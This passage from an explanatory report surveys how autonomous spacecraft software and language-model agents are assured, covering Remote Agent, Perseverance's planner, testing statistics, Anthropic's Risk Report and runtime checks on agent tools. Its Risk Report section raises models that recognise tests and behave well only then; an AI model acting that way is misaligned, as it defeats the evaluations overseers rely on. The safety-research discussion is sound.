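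The developers wrote a correction, but the project decided not to send it because nobody had tested it enough. They judged the deadlock very unlikely to recur in a shorter experiment, and prepared a procedure in case it did. In about ten hours overnight, they designed and tested a six-hour experiment to cover the remaining 30% of their objectives. It ran on Friday 21 May. Some supporting software failed to confirm a change in the ion engine's state, so Remote Agent had incorrect information about the spacecraft. The error did no harm, and the experiment met all its remaining objectives.

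That same Friday, the developers gave the model-checking group at NASA's Ames Research Center the executive's code and challenged them to find the fault. The group knew only that the fault involved communication between the planner and the executive. Some members read the code, picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and passed them to colleagues without saying where they thought the fault was. The colleagues rewrote the relevant part as a small Java program and checked it with Java PathFinder, a tool for translating Java programs for SPIN that the group had built after the 1997 work. By Sunday morning they had found the deadlock.

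The reconstruction suggests that model checking could have caught the fault before flight. But the reconstruction was not a fully independent test, because people in both halves of the group recognised the pattern from 1997, which helped them choose what to check. The 1997 effort could not have found this fault, because the developers wrote the faulty code after that effort ended. The researchers had also set out to evaluate the method, and did not have the resources to check the whole executive.

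The episode therefore supports part of each view. A search through every possible order of events can find a fault that hundreds of hours of testing miss. But a proof covers only the code that was checked, and the developers kept adding code. When the fault appeared in flight, the experiment recovered because operators could notice the problem, investigate it and take back control.

### Several layers of protection on Earth Observing One

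The Autonomous Sciencecraft software on Earth Observing One, a satellite that photographed the Earth, had to run for much longer than Remote Agent. NASA intended it as a six-month demonstration but kept it as the satellite's main operations software until 2017. The software had more than 100,000 lines of code. It analysed images on board and changed the satellite's plan to take more pictures of what it found.

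Before flight, the team reviewed more than 80 ways incorrect operation could harm the satellite. They tested ordinary, abnormal and extreme situations. They also had several layers of the system enforce the same flight rules: the operators' procedures, the planner, the executive that carried out the plans, the basic flight software and the hardware. If the planner scheduled something dangerous, a later layer could still block it. Chien judges this arrangement very effective in making operations reliable.

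The argument for layers is partly about probability. If two layers each miss one dangerous command in a hundred, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in ten thousand, and nobody has to prove either layer correct. But if both layers have the same mistake in the same rule, the second won't catch the commands that the mistake lets through the first. On Earth Observing One, the team generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's descriptions of activities and resources. This saved work and kept the layers consistent, but an error in a description could affect both.

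Anomalies still occurred, but Chien reports that most were systems engineering problems that showed up in the software, not basic programming errors such as misuse of memory. For example, the planner might expect a camera to cool in ten seconds when it actually takes twenty. The system could then fail even if each program did what its programmer intended. Static analysers look for basic programming errors, so they would not have caught most of these anomalies, though they may be one reason few basic errors were left to cause trouble in flight.

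The team later ran a further experiment on the same satellite with a second version of Livingstone, the fault-diagnosis engine from Remote Agent. The mission never used this version for regular operations.

### Perseverance's onboard planner

The most recent large example is the planner that schedules the Perseverance rover's activities. In the older method, operators on Earth fixed the time of every activity in advance. They could not predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they allowed generous margins. A study of the earlier Curiosity rover found that activities took 28% less time than allotted on average, and the rover often had time and energy to spare.

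With the new planner, operators send a list of activities with priorities, time windows and other constraints, and the rover schedules them. It takes the activities in order of priority and puts each one in a slot that satisfies the constraints, without going back to try other arrangements. This may produce a worse schedule, but it leaves more of the rover's slow processor free for other work. A second program starts activities earlier or later as conditions change, and requests a new schedule if the day departs too far from the plan. Both programs follow rules that engineers wrote, unlike the generative AI that JPL has used to plan some of the rover's routes.

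The planner has about 56,000 lines of code. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, describes how the team verified it before the first release. The team linked 154 requirements to 32 groups of tests. In one test, activity C could run only if activity A succeeded and activity B finished. An engineer forced A to fail, and the planner dropped C as it should. It kept activity D, which needed C only to have finished or never been scheduled, and activity E, which had the same dependency on D. The rover's drivers planned to link their activities this way so that one failure would not cancel the rest of the day's activities.

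Most of this testing took place in spring 2022, more than a year after the rover landed, so the team could use plans that Perseverance had already carried out. They converted plans from between its 100th and 600th Martian days and ran them with the planner in control. Most tests used a detailed software simulation, and a few used more realistic equipment, including a nearly identical rover on Earth.

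The campaign found and resolved 57 anomalies. Several of the serious ones involved heating, because the rover has to warm its motors and instruments before using them and the time this takes depends on the outside temperature. The team resolved some anomalies by correcting the software and others with workarounds, such as a new flight rule for operators to follow.

The team also used mathematical arguments, although the table above lists only static analysers for this planner. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the developers proved that the scheduler always finishes by showing that every part of it has a limited running time. To guarantee this, they replaced one iterative calculation with a lookup table. Chien counts this analysis as informal because people did it and no machine checked it. The developers also rejected a cleverer way for the planner to adjust its timing, because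 the benefit did not justify the extra code and testing.

The team then introduced the planner gradually. They rehearsed with the rover on Earth, and between May and July 2023 they gave the planner three short trials on Mars. More than 150 staff completed a training course on it. Regular use began on 5 October 2023.

By 25 September 2025 the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 Martian days. Chien, who contributed to the planner's development, reports very few anomalies, none of which forced the team back to the old method. The team returned to it only when the Sun came between Earth and Mars. In a later talk, also titled *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2026) adds that the rover revises its schedule 16 times a day on average, so operators cannot approve each version before it takes effect.

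The planner also made the rover more productive. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) report in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity, paper finds* (2026) covers a paper that found an increase in science productivity of more than 10%. Operators can also mark some activities as optional, to run only if the rover has energy left. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that 96% of these optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the rover's direct activities.

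These gains explain why the mission accepted a less predictable schedule, but they do not measure safety. Two years of operation without a serious failure is better evidence of safety, though the team had that evidence only after putting the planner in control. The team's earlier assurance came from the tests, reviews and trials before October 2023.

### Defects that remain after testing

Testing can find faults but cannot show that none are left. Chien cites published rates of residual defects, the faults that remain in software after its developers finish checking it. Those rates give a rough estimate of how many faults would remain in a program the size of Perseverance's planner.

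| Kind of software | Residual defects per 1,000 lines | Equivalent for 56,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle avionics | 0.1 | about 6 |
| Leading software companies | 0.2 | about 11 |
| Broad survey of software reliability | 1.4 | about 78 |
| Survey of military systems | 5 to 55 | 280 to 3,080 |

The planner's actual defect rate is unknown, and a defect in a rarely used message matters much less than one in the heating controls. But even at the shuttle's rate, a program of this size would fly with several defects. Engineers who rely on testing have to expect faults in operation, so they also build safeguards and plan for recovery.

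### Four obstacles to formal methods

If testing has this weakness, proof might seem the obvious remedy. Chien gives four reasons why engineers have seldom used it for autonomous spacecraft.

Formal methods need precise specifications. To verify a planner, engineers need its model of the spacecraft, a description of how its algorithm works, and a statement of what makes a plan valid. The last two take a lot of effort to write and serve mainly to make the analysis possible. They may also contain mistakes, in which case someone has to verify them too.

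Spacecraft are also hard to represent in the languages that formal tools accept. A rover's schedule depends on its location, the direction its instruments point, continuously varying quantities such as battery charge, and clocks of different precision. The description of the Mars propellant plant in the previous section avoided much of this difficulty by reducing every flow to one of four values. Perseverance's planner must calculate how much charge will remain after a nap, a period of heating and a drive, so reducing charge to four values would remove much of what engineers need to check.

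A complete search may take too long. Proving that two activities never overlap, for instance, may require searching every possible order of events. An incomplete search can still find faults faster than ordinary testing, but it cannot show that none remain. Faster computers help, but for many of these problems the work grows exponentially with the size of the program. Many programs also lack the convenient structure of the propellant plant.

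Finally, getting good results from model checking takes rare expertise. Someone has to decide which parts of a program to model and how to keep the model small enough to check, and few spacecraft engineers are trained to do this. World-class specialists in formal methods carried out the model checking of Curiosity's software.

Chien thinks formal methods may offer the best chance of reliable autonomy as software becomes more complex, because the number of test cases grows very rapidly and human reviewers cannot keep up. His review shows which methods were enough for the systems that had flown by 2022, but it does not show that the same methods will be enough for more complex ones.

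### What the tests and safeguards assumed

Defenders of closed assumptions can accept this history and argue that the tests and protective layers depended on those assumptions too. Remote Agent supports this argument. Every testbed had the same fixed interfaces for commands and information and the same range of possible responses. Only the realism of the responses differed. Nayak and colleagues could therefore run hundreds of tests on cheap simulators and expect the results to hold on the spacecraft.

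The fixed interfaces also made the safety analysis manageable. Remote Agent could harm the spacecraft in only two ways: by using too much memory, processing time or radio capacity, or by sending an improper command. The team tested the first by running a script that used up those resources. For the second, specialists in each part of the spacecraft read records of test runs, and a program checked the commands against the flight rules. The specialists and the program both needed a known command set and written rules to judge clearly which commands were improper.

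Each of the five layers on Earth Observing One could block a dangerous command only if its designers knew what the command did and which rule it would break. The layers gave good protection against a fault in one of them, but a hazard that the safety review missed could pass through all five.

Parjan and Gaines describe the conditions Perseverance's planner would meet as an "unbounded problem space" that the team had to reduce to a finite number of tests. Records from hundreds of days on Mars helped the team do this, in effect serving as part of an environment model. The workarounds also depended on written rules, because operators still chose the activities in each plan and could follow a new flight rule.

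This reply is convincing about commands and rules, but less so about the plan space. Nobody checked every schedule that Perseverance's planner could produce, or every plan that Remote Agent could. The engineers tested a sample and relied on safeguards for the rest. Knowing the limits of the plan space helped them choose good samples, as with the 25 moments for Remote Agent.

Recovery from the ground depended least on predicting what would go wrong. Nobody had foreseen the deadlock on Deep Space One, but the operators could still deal with it. They needed commands whose effects they knew and a spacecraft that could safely wait while they worked. Deep Space One could run its engine for some extra hours without danger, but a spacecraft in the middle of a landing cannot wait, and a command that disabled its control software could destroy it.

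## The case that language-model agents cannot be assured before deployment

Perseverance's engineers tested only a sample of the schedules its planner could produce, but they had written the planner's rules and could explain what each one was for. Nobody can explain a language model in that way, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that a training program adjusted. Some researchers conclude that no feasible amount of work before deployment can give strong confidence in what such a model will do.

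Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two specialists in safety-critical software, make this case in detail in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They start from aircraft flight control and nuclear shutdown systems, whose developers must understand almost completely how the critical parts work, what could go wrong and why the safeguards are enough. They call this approach the dependability perspective. Under the trustworthiness perspective, by contrast, careful training, analysis and testing can justify some confidence in a learned component itself. They see merit in both and place real systems on a spectrum between them.

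Applied to agents, the argument has five premises:

1. Strong confidence in a critical component before use requires either near-complete understanding of it or a very large amount of failure-free testing.
2. Developers do not have that understanding of a language model, because training produced it and no specification describes what each part should do.
3. An agent with an open task will meet situations that nobody listed, so any proof about it depends on assumptions that may fail in operation.
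4. Testing cannot make up for missing understanding when the tolerable failure rate is very low.
5. Test results carry over to operation only if the agent treats similar inputs similarly and behaves in tests as it would in use.

The conclusion is that nobody can have the confidence in an agent, before deployment, that aviation demands of flight software.

The premises would support conclusions of different strengths. If premise 3 were decisive, assurance before deployment would be impossible in principle. Premise 2 makes it infeasible at present, though better tools could change that. Premise 4 makes it infeasible to the standard of flight software, but a lower standard might still be met. For example, someone can believe that no agent is fit to fly an airliner and still think testing can qualify one to book travel.

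### Is assurance impossible in principle?

Bloomfield and Rushby write that assumptions about the environment are often the most difficult and error-prone part of engineering a system, even a conventional one. They also doubt that unusual cases become rarer as engineers collect more of them. In one San Francisco accident, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a self-driving car that then dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any set of training examples would have included that.

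Spacecraft engineers also faced situations they had not listed. Deep Space One's turns, for example, took far longer than its testers had assumed. If unlisted situations made assurance impossible, they would make it impossible for every machine used outside the laboratory. Premise 3 therefore shows only that a proof about an agent must be conditional, as every proof about a spacecraft was. The problem may still be much worse for agents, but that depends on how often the conditions fail and how much harm results.

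Any claim that assurance is impossible in principle also faces a mathematical objection. A language model with fixed weights can process only a limited length of text, so the number of possible inputs is finite. For each input, the network computes definite probabilities for the next token. A finite search could therefore answer any precise question about those probabilities, given enough time.

The objection is correct but of little practical help. A model checker covered more than 10⁵⁵ states of the Mars propellant plant in 29 seconds, so the number of texts is not the main difficulty. The checker could do this because the plant had a short description, with a few lines for each valve and tank, whereas a network's only complete description is its weights. A search of the network's possible texts would also leave out much of what makes an agent risky. An agent that saves notes in a file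 and reads them later has a memory larger than its text limit, and the websites and people that respond to it are not part of the network. Someone would also have to define failure in terms of sequences of text fragments before any search could begin.

### What engineers can inspect in a network

In conventional assurance, verification has three parts. Engineers show that the specification captures the requirements, which Bloomfield and Rushby call intent. They show that the program does what the specification says, which is correctness. They also show that anything in the program that does not come from a requirement is harmless, which is innocuity. For example, if a program needs only the trigonometric functions from a software library but includes the whole library, engineers have to show that the rest of the library is harmless.

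None of these tasks has a clear starting point in a language model. Engineers have no specification to compare with either the requirements or the weights. Showing innocuity becomes the largest task, because no individual weight comes from a requirement.

A small network shows what engineers can do when there is a precise requirement. Suppose a network controls the heated box from the first section and reads its temperature *t* on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two units, and each outputs zero when its calculation gives a negative number:

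u = max(0, 0.6 − t)
v = max(0, 0.2 − t)
heater power = 2u − v

The heater must stay off at temperatures of 0.6 or more. A checker divides the problem into cases by which units are active. At 0.6 and above, neither unit is active, so the power is zero and the requirement holds. In every other case the formula is a straight line, which is also easy to check.

Each additional unit can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 such units could have as many as 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Checkers can rule out many of them together, but the work still grows quickly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that formal methods can verify low-dimension networks, but not networks as large and complex as those they are concerned with, which also lack formal specifications.

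In the two-unit network, an engineer can identify the number 0.6 as what enforces the requirement. In a large trained network, one behaviour usually depends on many weights, each of which also affects other behaviours, so an engineer cannot trace each requirement to the part that implements it. Researchers have linked some learned concepts to particular clusters of artificial neurons, but Bloomfield and Rushby judged in 2024 that this was still some way from the understanding that assurance needs.

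Much of the work on larger networks concerns robustness, the property that a small change to an input does not abruptly change the output. Researchers can state this mathematically without defining what a pedestrian looks like. But a perfectly robust network could still consistently mistake pedestrians for lamp posts. By 2024, even robustness guarantees had scaled only to relatively simple systems, not to the object detector of a self-driving car.

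This is the premise that progress is most likely to weaken. AI systems now help produce computer-checked proofs of major mathematical results, so the labour of proving something about a network may soon matter less, although even a better prover would need a precise statement to prove.

### Learned models of the world

Any system that acts effectively needs a model of its surroundings. A traditional control system reads sensors directly and applies equations that its engineers chose. A self-driving car has to build much of its model as it drives, using trained networks to identify what its cameras and other sensors detect. If the model omits a pedestrian, the car could hit them even if its planned route passes a flawless check against that model.

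Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with the Uber car that killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. The classification then changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", so the tracking software never correctly predicted her path. The car's method of combining sensor readings was unusually poor. Developers now use better methods, but Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody knows how to assure them.

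*Models are Central to AI Assurance* argues that language models have a deeper problem. They learn statistical associations in text and, according to the paper, have no explicit model of the situation they are discussing. The paper concludes that they are "completely unpredictable". That is too strong, since language models now answer many kinds of question correctly almost every time, and the paper itself allows that training may produce implicit models of the world. The case for premise 2 does not depend on the stronger claim, because although an agent may have an accurate implicit model of a company's travel policy, engineers still lack a way to establish that accuracy before the agent acts on it.

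In 2000, Pecheur warned that verification in advance becomes problematic for adaptive systems. The warning also applies to language-model agents, though less directly, because a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed. However, developers can change how the model handles the next request by putting hundreds of worked examples in its input, a change that once required further training. An agent's input grows with every tool result, so its behaviour can change during a task, and text from a stranger's web page may cause some of that change.

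### How much a run without failures can show

If engineers cannot understand the component, they can still count its failures. Suppose an agent fails each task with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need a run so long that an agent failing at that rate would have at most a 5% chance of completing it:

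(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tasks needed | Time for one copy, at an hour per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about 12 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | about 340 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | about 340,000 years |

Developers can run many copies of an agent at once. A thousand copies would finish 30,000 one-hour tasks in 30 hours, so ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is practical if someone can judge the results. Ruling out the rate in the bottom row would still take a thousand copies about 340 years.

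The figure of one in a billion comes from aviation, where regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, which implies a failure rate of at most about one per billion hours. They also calculate that, if testers know nothing else about a system, *n* hours without failure give about even odds of another *n* hours without one. Reaching even odds of a billion failure-free hours would therefore take some 115,000 years of testing, a third of the time needed for 95% confidence.

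An agent that meets the requirement can easily fail a test like this. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure. After one failure, testers need about 47,000 tasks in total to reach the same conclusion. If the developers retrain the model to correct the fault, they have a new system, so testers must start the count again. Remote Agent's team rejected late corrections for much the same reason.

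The formula also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of the tasks the agent will face in operation. Testers can collect a fair sample for a stable job such as sorting invoices, but this is much harder when users keep inventing new tasks or someone is trying to mislead the agent.

### Consistency from one attempt to the next

Failures also accumulate within a task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without an error with probability

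0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To complete 99% of such tasks, an agent would need an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step. This calculation assumes that any error ruins the task, but an agent may notice and correct a mistake.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. *EarthRecord* (2026) describes a test in which agents used four decades of satellite images to answer 226 questions about changes to the land. Each agent tried every question three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time on 193 questions, wrong every time on 20, and right once or twice on the other 13. Its average accuracy was 89%. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have been right every time on about 158 questions and would hardly ever have been wrong all three times.

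So most of its errors came from particular questions it could not answer. For agents like this, the 37% figure underestimates the chance of success on a chain of easy steps and overestimates it on a chain with one step that the agent always gets wrong. Repeating the work would not help much. Taking the majority answer from three attempts would have raised Opus 5.5's score from an average of about 201 questions to 203.

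Weaker models were less consistent. GPT-6 Luna was right once or twice on 100 of the 226 questions, so one successful attempt is weak evidence that it will succeed again.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured consistency on much easier material in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. They reached 100% when one success in four was enough, so they could answer the questions but did not do so reliably.

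These figures do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the tests used single questions and answers, not agents with tools. The result matters more for premise 5, because testers always have to infer from the inputs they tried how a system will handle similar inputs they did not try. Remote Agent's team could do this because they knew when a plan's structure would change and could test on either side of that point. When a model answers one question correctly and fails a close variant, testers have no such boundary to work with.

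### Why flight software needs less testing

The same statistics apply to flight software, and nobody tested an airliner's control system for 115,000 years. If aircraft can be safe without such testing, it seems unfair to require it of agents.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that aircraft engineers have evidence about their software before they test it. Suppose the requirements, analysis and reviews leave them 95% confident that the software contains no dangerous fault. Software without such a fault will never fail dangerously, so even before testing, the chance of a future dangerous failure is at most 5%. Given that starting point, after *n* hours of testing without failure, the probability of another 10*n* hours without failure is about 96% in the worst case. For a system about which the testers knew nothing, the assumptions behind the even odds give only 9%.

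The engineers can also gather evidence in stages. In the first year only a few aircraft carry the new software, so the engineers might need confidence in just 100,000 hours of operation. That takes 10,000 hours of testing, which ten copies could complete in about six weeks. The first year's flights then provide evidence for the second year, when more aircraft are in service.

Nearly all of this advantage comes from the initial 95% confidence, which engineers gained by understanding the software. Systems with learned components may not justify that confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby make an exception for uses where a failure does not immediately threaten lives. In those cases, carefully chosen training data and checks during operation might provide some initial confidence, and a feasible amount of testing could provide the rest. A company that builds an agent on someone else's general-purpose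 model has less basis for such confidence, because it did not choose the training data. The model's developer cannot list all the hazards, because they depend on how customers use the model.

The aviation standard is also higher than anything autonomous spacecraft met. Perseverance's planner carried out 384 plans without a fault that forced the team back to the old method. By the formula above, that record rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 130 plans. An agent's developers could run 384 tests in an afternoon, but they could not so easily match what the rover's team knew before the first plan ran on Mars: the rules in the program, the tests for each of 154 requirements, and why the scheduler would always finish. More testing would not close the gap between spacecraft and agents, which lies mainly in this knowledge.

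### Anthropic's argument about its own models

Engineers present their reasons for trusting a critical system in an assurance case, which links a main claim to smaller claims and the evidence for each. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a similar structure. In it, the company argues that catastrophe is unlikely to result from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One of its claims is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models.

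Experience with earlier models provides the initial confidence here that engineering analysis provides for flight software. Anthropic lists two limitations that directly affect this reasoning. Abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make earlier models a poor guide. Models may also recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass. The 3/p formula does not account for this behaviour, which is impossible for a thermostat.

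Anthropic has become less confident, raising its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The commentary adds that the company had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that helps protect against chemical and biological misuse.

METR, an organisation that evaluates risks from AI, reviewed the argument externally in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic and colleagues agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were strong. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They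 describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about another part of the document, this time with extensive access to non-public data. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

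A model's limited capability is a legitimate reason to expect little harm, but that reason weakens as models become more capable. Remote Agent's engineers also relied on limits to what their software could do, but they set those limits themselves, through a fixed set of commands and a switch that could disconnect the software. A more capable planner would still have had to work within them.

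## The case that an agent's world can be closed by design

Remote Agent could affect its spacecraft only through a fixed set of commands, whatever its planner produced. Some researchers want to build language-model agents the same way. They accept that a language model can take any text as input and that nobody can predict everything it will write. But text changes nothing until a program acts on it, and developers choose which programs an agent can reach. On this view, whether an agent's world is open depends on how the agent is deployed, so engineers can close that world by design.

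An ambitious version of the idea would verify an agent's actions against a mathematical model of the world. A more modest version restricts what the agent can do so that very little of the world needs to be modelled.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the ambitious version of this case in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* supplies an auditable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least a bound on the probability of harm in that model.

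The scheme includes a world model because safety usually depends on outcomes. Whether the output "open valve 3" is dangerous, for example, depends on what is in the pipe, so checking the output alone is not enough. The scheme makes no assumption about how the AI system works inside, so if it worked, nobody would need to explain a language model's weights to verify its outputs. Like the onboard verifier that Mussot and colleagues proposed for satellites, it treats the decision-maker as untrusted and checks its outputs.

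Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety each would give. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physics rank higher still. They rank specifications in a similar way, from the intuitions of a pool of human judges, through hand-written rules for a few properties, to a complete account of everything people might want. A single system can mix levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

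To model people, they suggest listing a range of possible behaviours without predicting which will occur. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour listed.

Such a proof is still conditional, as the turnstile proof was. Dalrymple and colleagues account for errors in the model with the same arithmetic that applies to an agent's errors over many steps. If the model has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for 1,000 steps has at least a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being safe in the real world.

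### The dispute over world models

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that this moves the problem without solving it, because someone then has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on studying the threats directly. The talk's example comes from an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, which proposed requiring a proof that each DNA sequence is safe for humans before a machine synthesises it. Biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does, so Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

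Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the general objection and offered three answers. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but avoids overstating it. Second, an AI system that can carry out elaborate dangerous plans must predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. Third, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

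The argument from dangerous plans is the weakest of these. It shows that a machine could contain an accurate model, but the proposal needs a model that people can audit. The paper concedes that accuracy and interpretability may conflict where human behaviour is involved. The point about explicit assumptions is sound, though explicit assumptions can still be false.

Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, gave a fuller answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model can be correct without being exact. One that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right even though it cannot give the temperature. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation, because it includes everything that can happen and probably some things that cannot. For a new virus, Ammann would check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and block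 every sequence that might produce such a protein. The check would not have to predict the course of an illness. It would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann acknowledges that it is beyond current capabilities.

Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's reply, described a simpler arrangement. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the synthesis machine would make only those. The machine would only have to compare each sequence with the list, so it would need no model of the human body. People would still have to make the biological judgement, but they would make it in advance. The drawback is that researchers would have to wait for the board whenever they wanted something new.

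The two sides disagree less about natural language than their rhetoric suggests. Ammann thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains, but considers natural language too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Another commenter, who had attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted, complained that advocates call the approach feasible for closed domains but important for AI in general. The complaint is fair for language-model agents, since most of their tasks arrive in natural language.

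Progress on the ambitious version has been slow. In early 2026, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* still described verifiable learned world models as a vision, though it pointed to progress on parts of it, such as learning models whose error can be measured. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate prediction alone does not make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates. Most existing systems for language-model agents take the modest route.

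### Limiting what an agent can do

Suppose an online shop gives an agent two tools, one that looks up an order and one that refunds it. The developers can restrict the agent in four ways:

- The *tool list* leaves out everything else, so the agent cannot change prices or delete accounts.
- *Typed arguments* restrict what the agent can put into a tool call. The refund tool accepts an order number and always pays back the price of that order, so the agent cannot enter an amount.
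- *Permissions* limit it to the orders of the customer who has logged in.
- A *temporal rule* requires a lookup before each refund and allows one refund per order.

If the customer has three orders and each is untouched, looked up or refunded, there are 3³ = 27 states. A model checker can search all of them to confirm that no order is ever refunded twice. The result holds whatever the customer types and whatever the language model writes, because the check allows for any text. This is a sound over-approximation of human language, and it takes very little compute.

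The check does not show that the refund was deserved. The agent can refund a customer who lies about a broken lamp without breaking any rule. It also answers the customer in free text, so it can promise a second refund that the tools would block. If the developers add an email tool or a command line, the range of possible effects becomes very wide again.

Real systems enforce such rules in two main places. One is *runtime enforcement*, which checks each action as the agent proposes it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one such system, AgentSpec. Its users write rules in a small purpose-built language. Each rule names the kind of action that triggers it, a condition to test, and a response, such as blocking the action, logging it or redirecting the agent. In the refund example, a refund call would trigger the rule, which would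 block the call if the order had already been refunded. AgentSpec's developers reported that it prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and every hazardous action by simulated robots, and that each rule took milliseconds to check.

Runtime enforcement can only check steps the agent has already proposed. An alternative is to check the whole workflow before it runs. Many developers write an agent as a graph, where each node is a model call, a tool or a decision, and the edges show which nodes can follow which. AgentProof, another system in the survey, extracts this graph from programs written in four common agent frameworks. It turns each temporal policy into a small state machine, then steps through the graph and the state machine together.

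Suppose a policy requires a person to approve every payment. The state machine needs two states, "approved" and "not approved", and the checker searches for any path that reaches a payment in the "not approved" state. A graph of 5,000 nodes gives at most 10,000 combinations of node and state, which helps explain why AgentProof can finish in under a second at that size. In a trial on 18 workflows, it found structural defects in 27% and violations of a human-approval policy in 55%. The sample is small, but an engineer can fix these faults before anyone uses the agent.

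AgentProof needs a graph that is fixed in advance, but many agents work out their steps as they go. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) instead has the language model write a new graph for each request, and verifies it before the agent calls any tool. In one example, a plan for cancelling an airline booking looks up the booking, calculates how long ago the customer made it, cancels if that was within 24 hours and otherwise declines. The airline's policy also requires the agent to check that the customer has not already flown. The verifier finds a path to "cancel" that skips this check, rejects the plan, and returns an explanation that the model can use to repair the plan.

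The verifier also confirms that every tool call will receive valid inputs and that the plan cannot get stuck partway. These proofs rely on a written contract for each tool that states what the tool needs and returns. The contracts serve as a small world model, so Soteria has all three parts of the guaranteed-safe scheme, on the scale of an airline's booking system. Since the agent may depart from its plan, a monitor checks each call at runtime.

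### Permission to rebook a trip

Rules like these are easy to state when a company already has a written policy. Armesto and Kolb consider how to set bounds for a vaguer request, such as the one to rebook a trip after a vendor moves the meeting. Before the agent acts, they would have the system settle four matters in writing:

- *Meaning:* which traveller, trip and meeting the request refers to, and what counts as success, such as arriving before the meeting in the same cabin class.
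- *Evidence:* which sources the agent may rely on. It must use the current travel policy and flight availability less than 15 minutes old.
- *Method:* the steps it must follow, including releasing any held fare if it asks for approval and does not get it.
- *Authority:* what it may do without asking.

An action is authorised only if it passes on all four. Armesto and Kolb call the set of such actions the *delegation envelope*.

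| Situation | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Domestic trip, same cabin, fare rises by no more than 200 | Hold the fare and draft a notification |
| Fare rise close to the limit | Ask first |
| International trip, visa risk, exception to policy, or fare rise above the limit | Refer the decision to someone with authority |

Even in the first row the agent only holds the fare. Buying the ticket needs approval.

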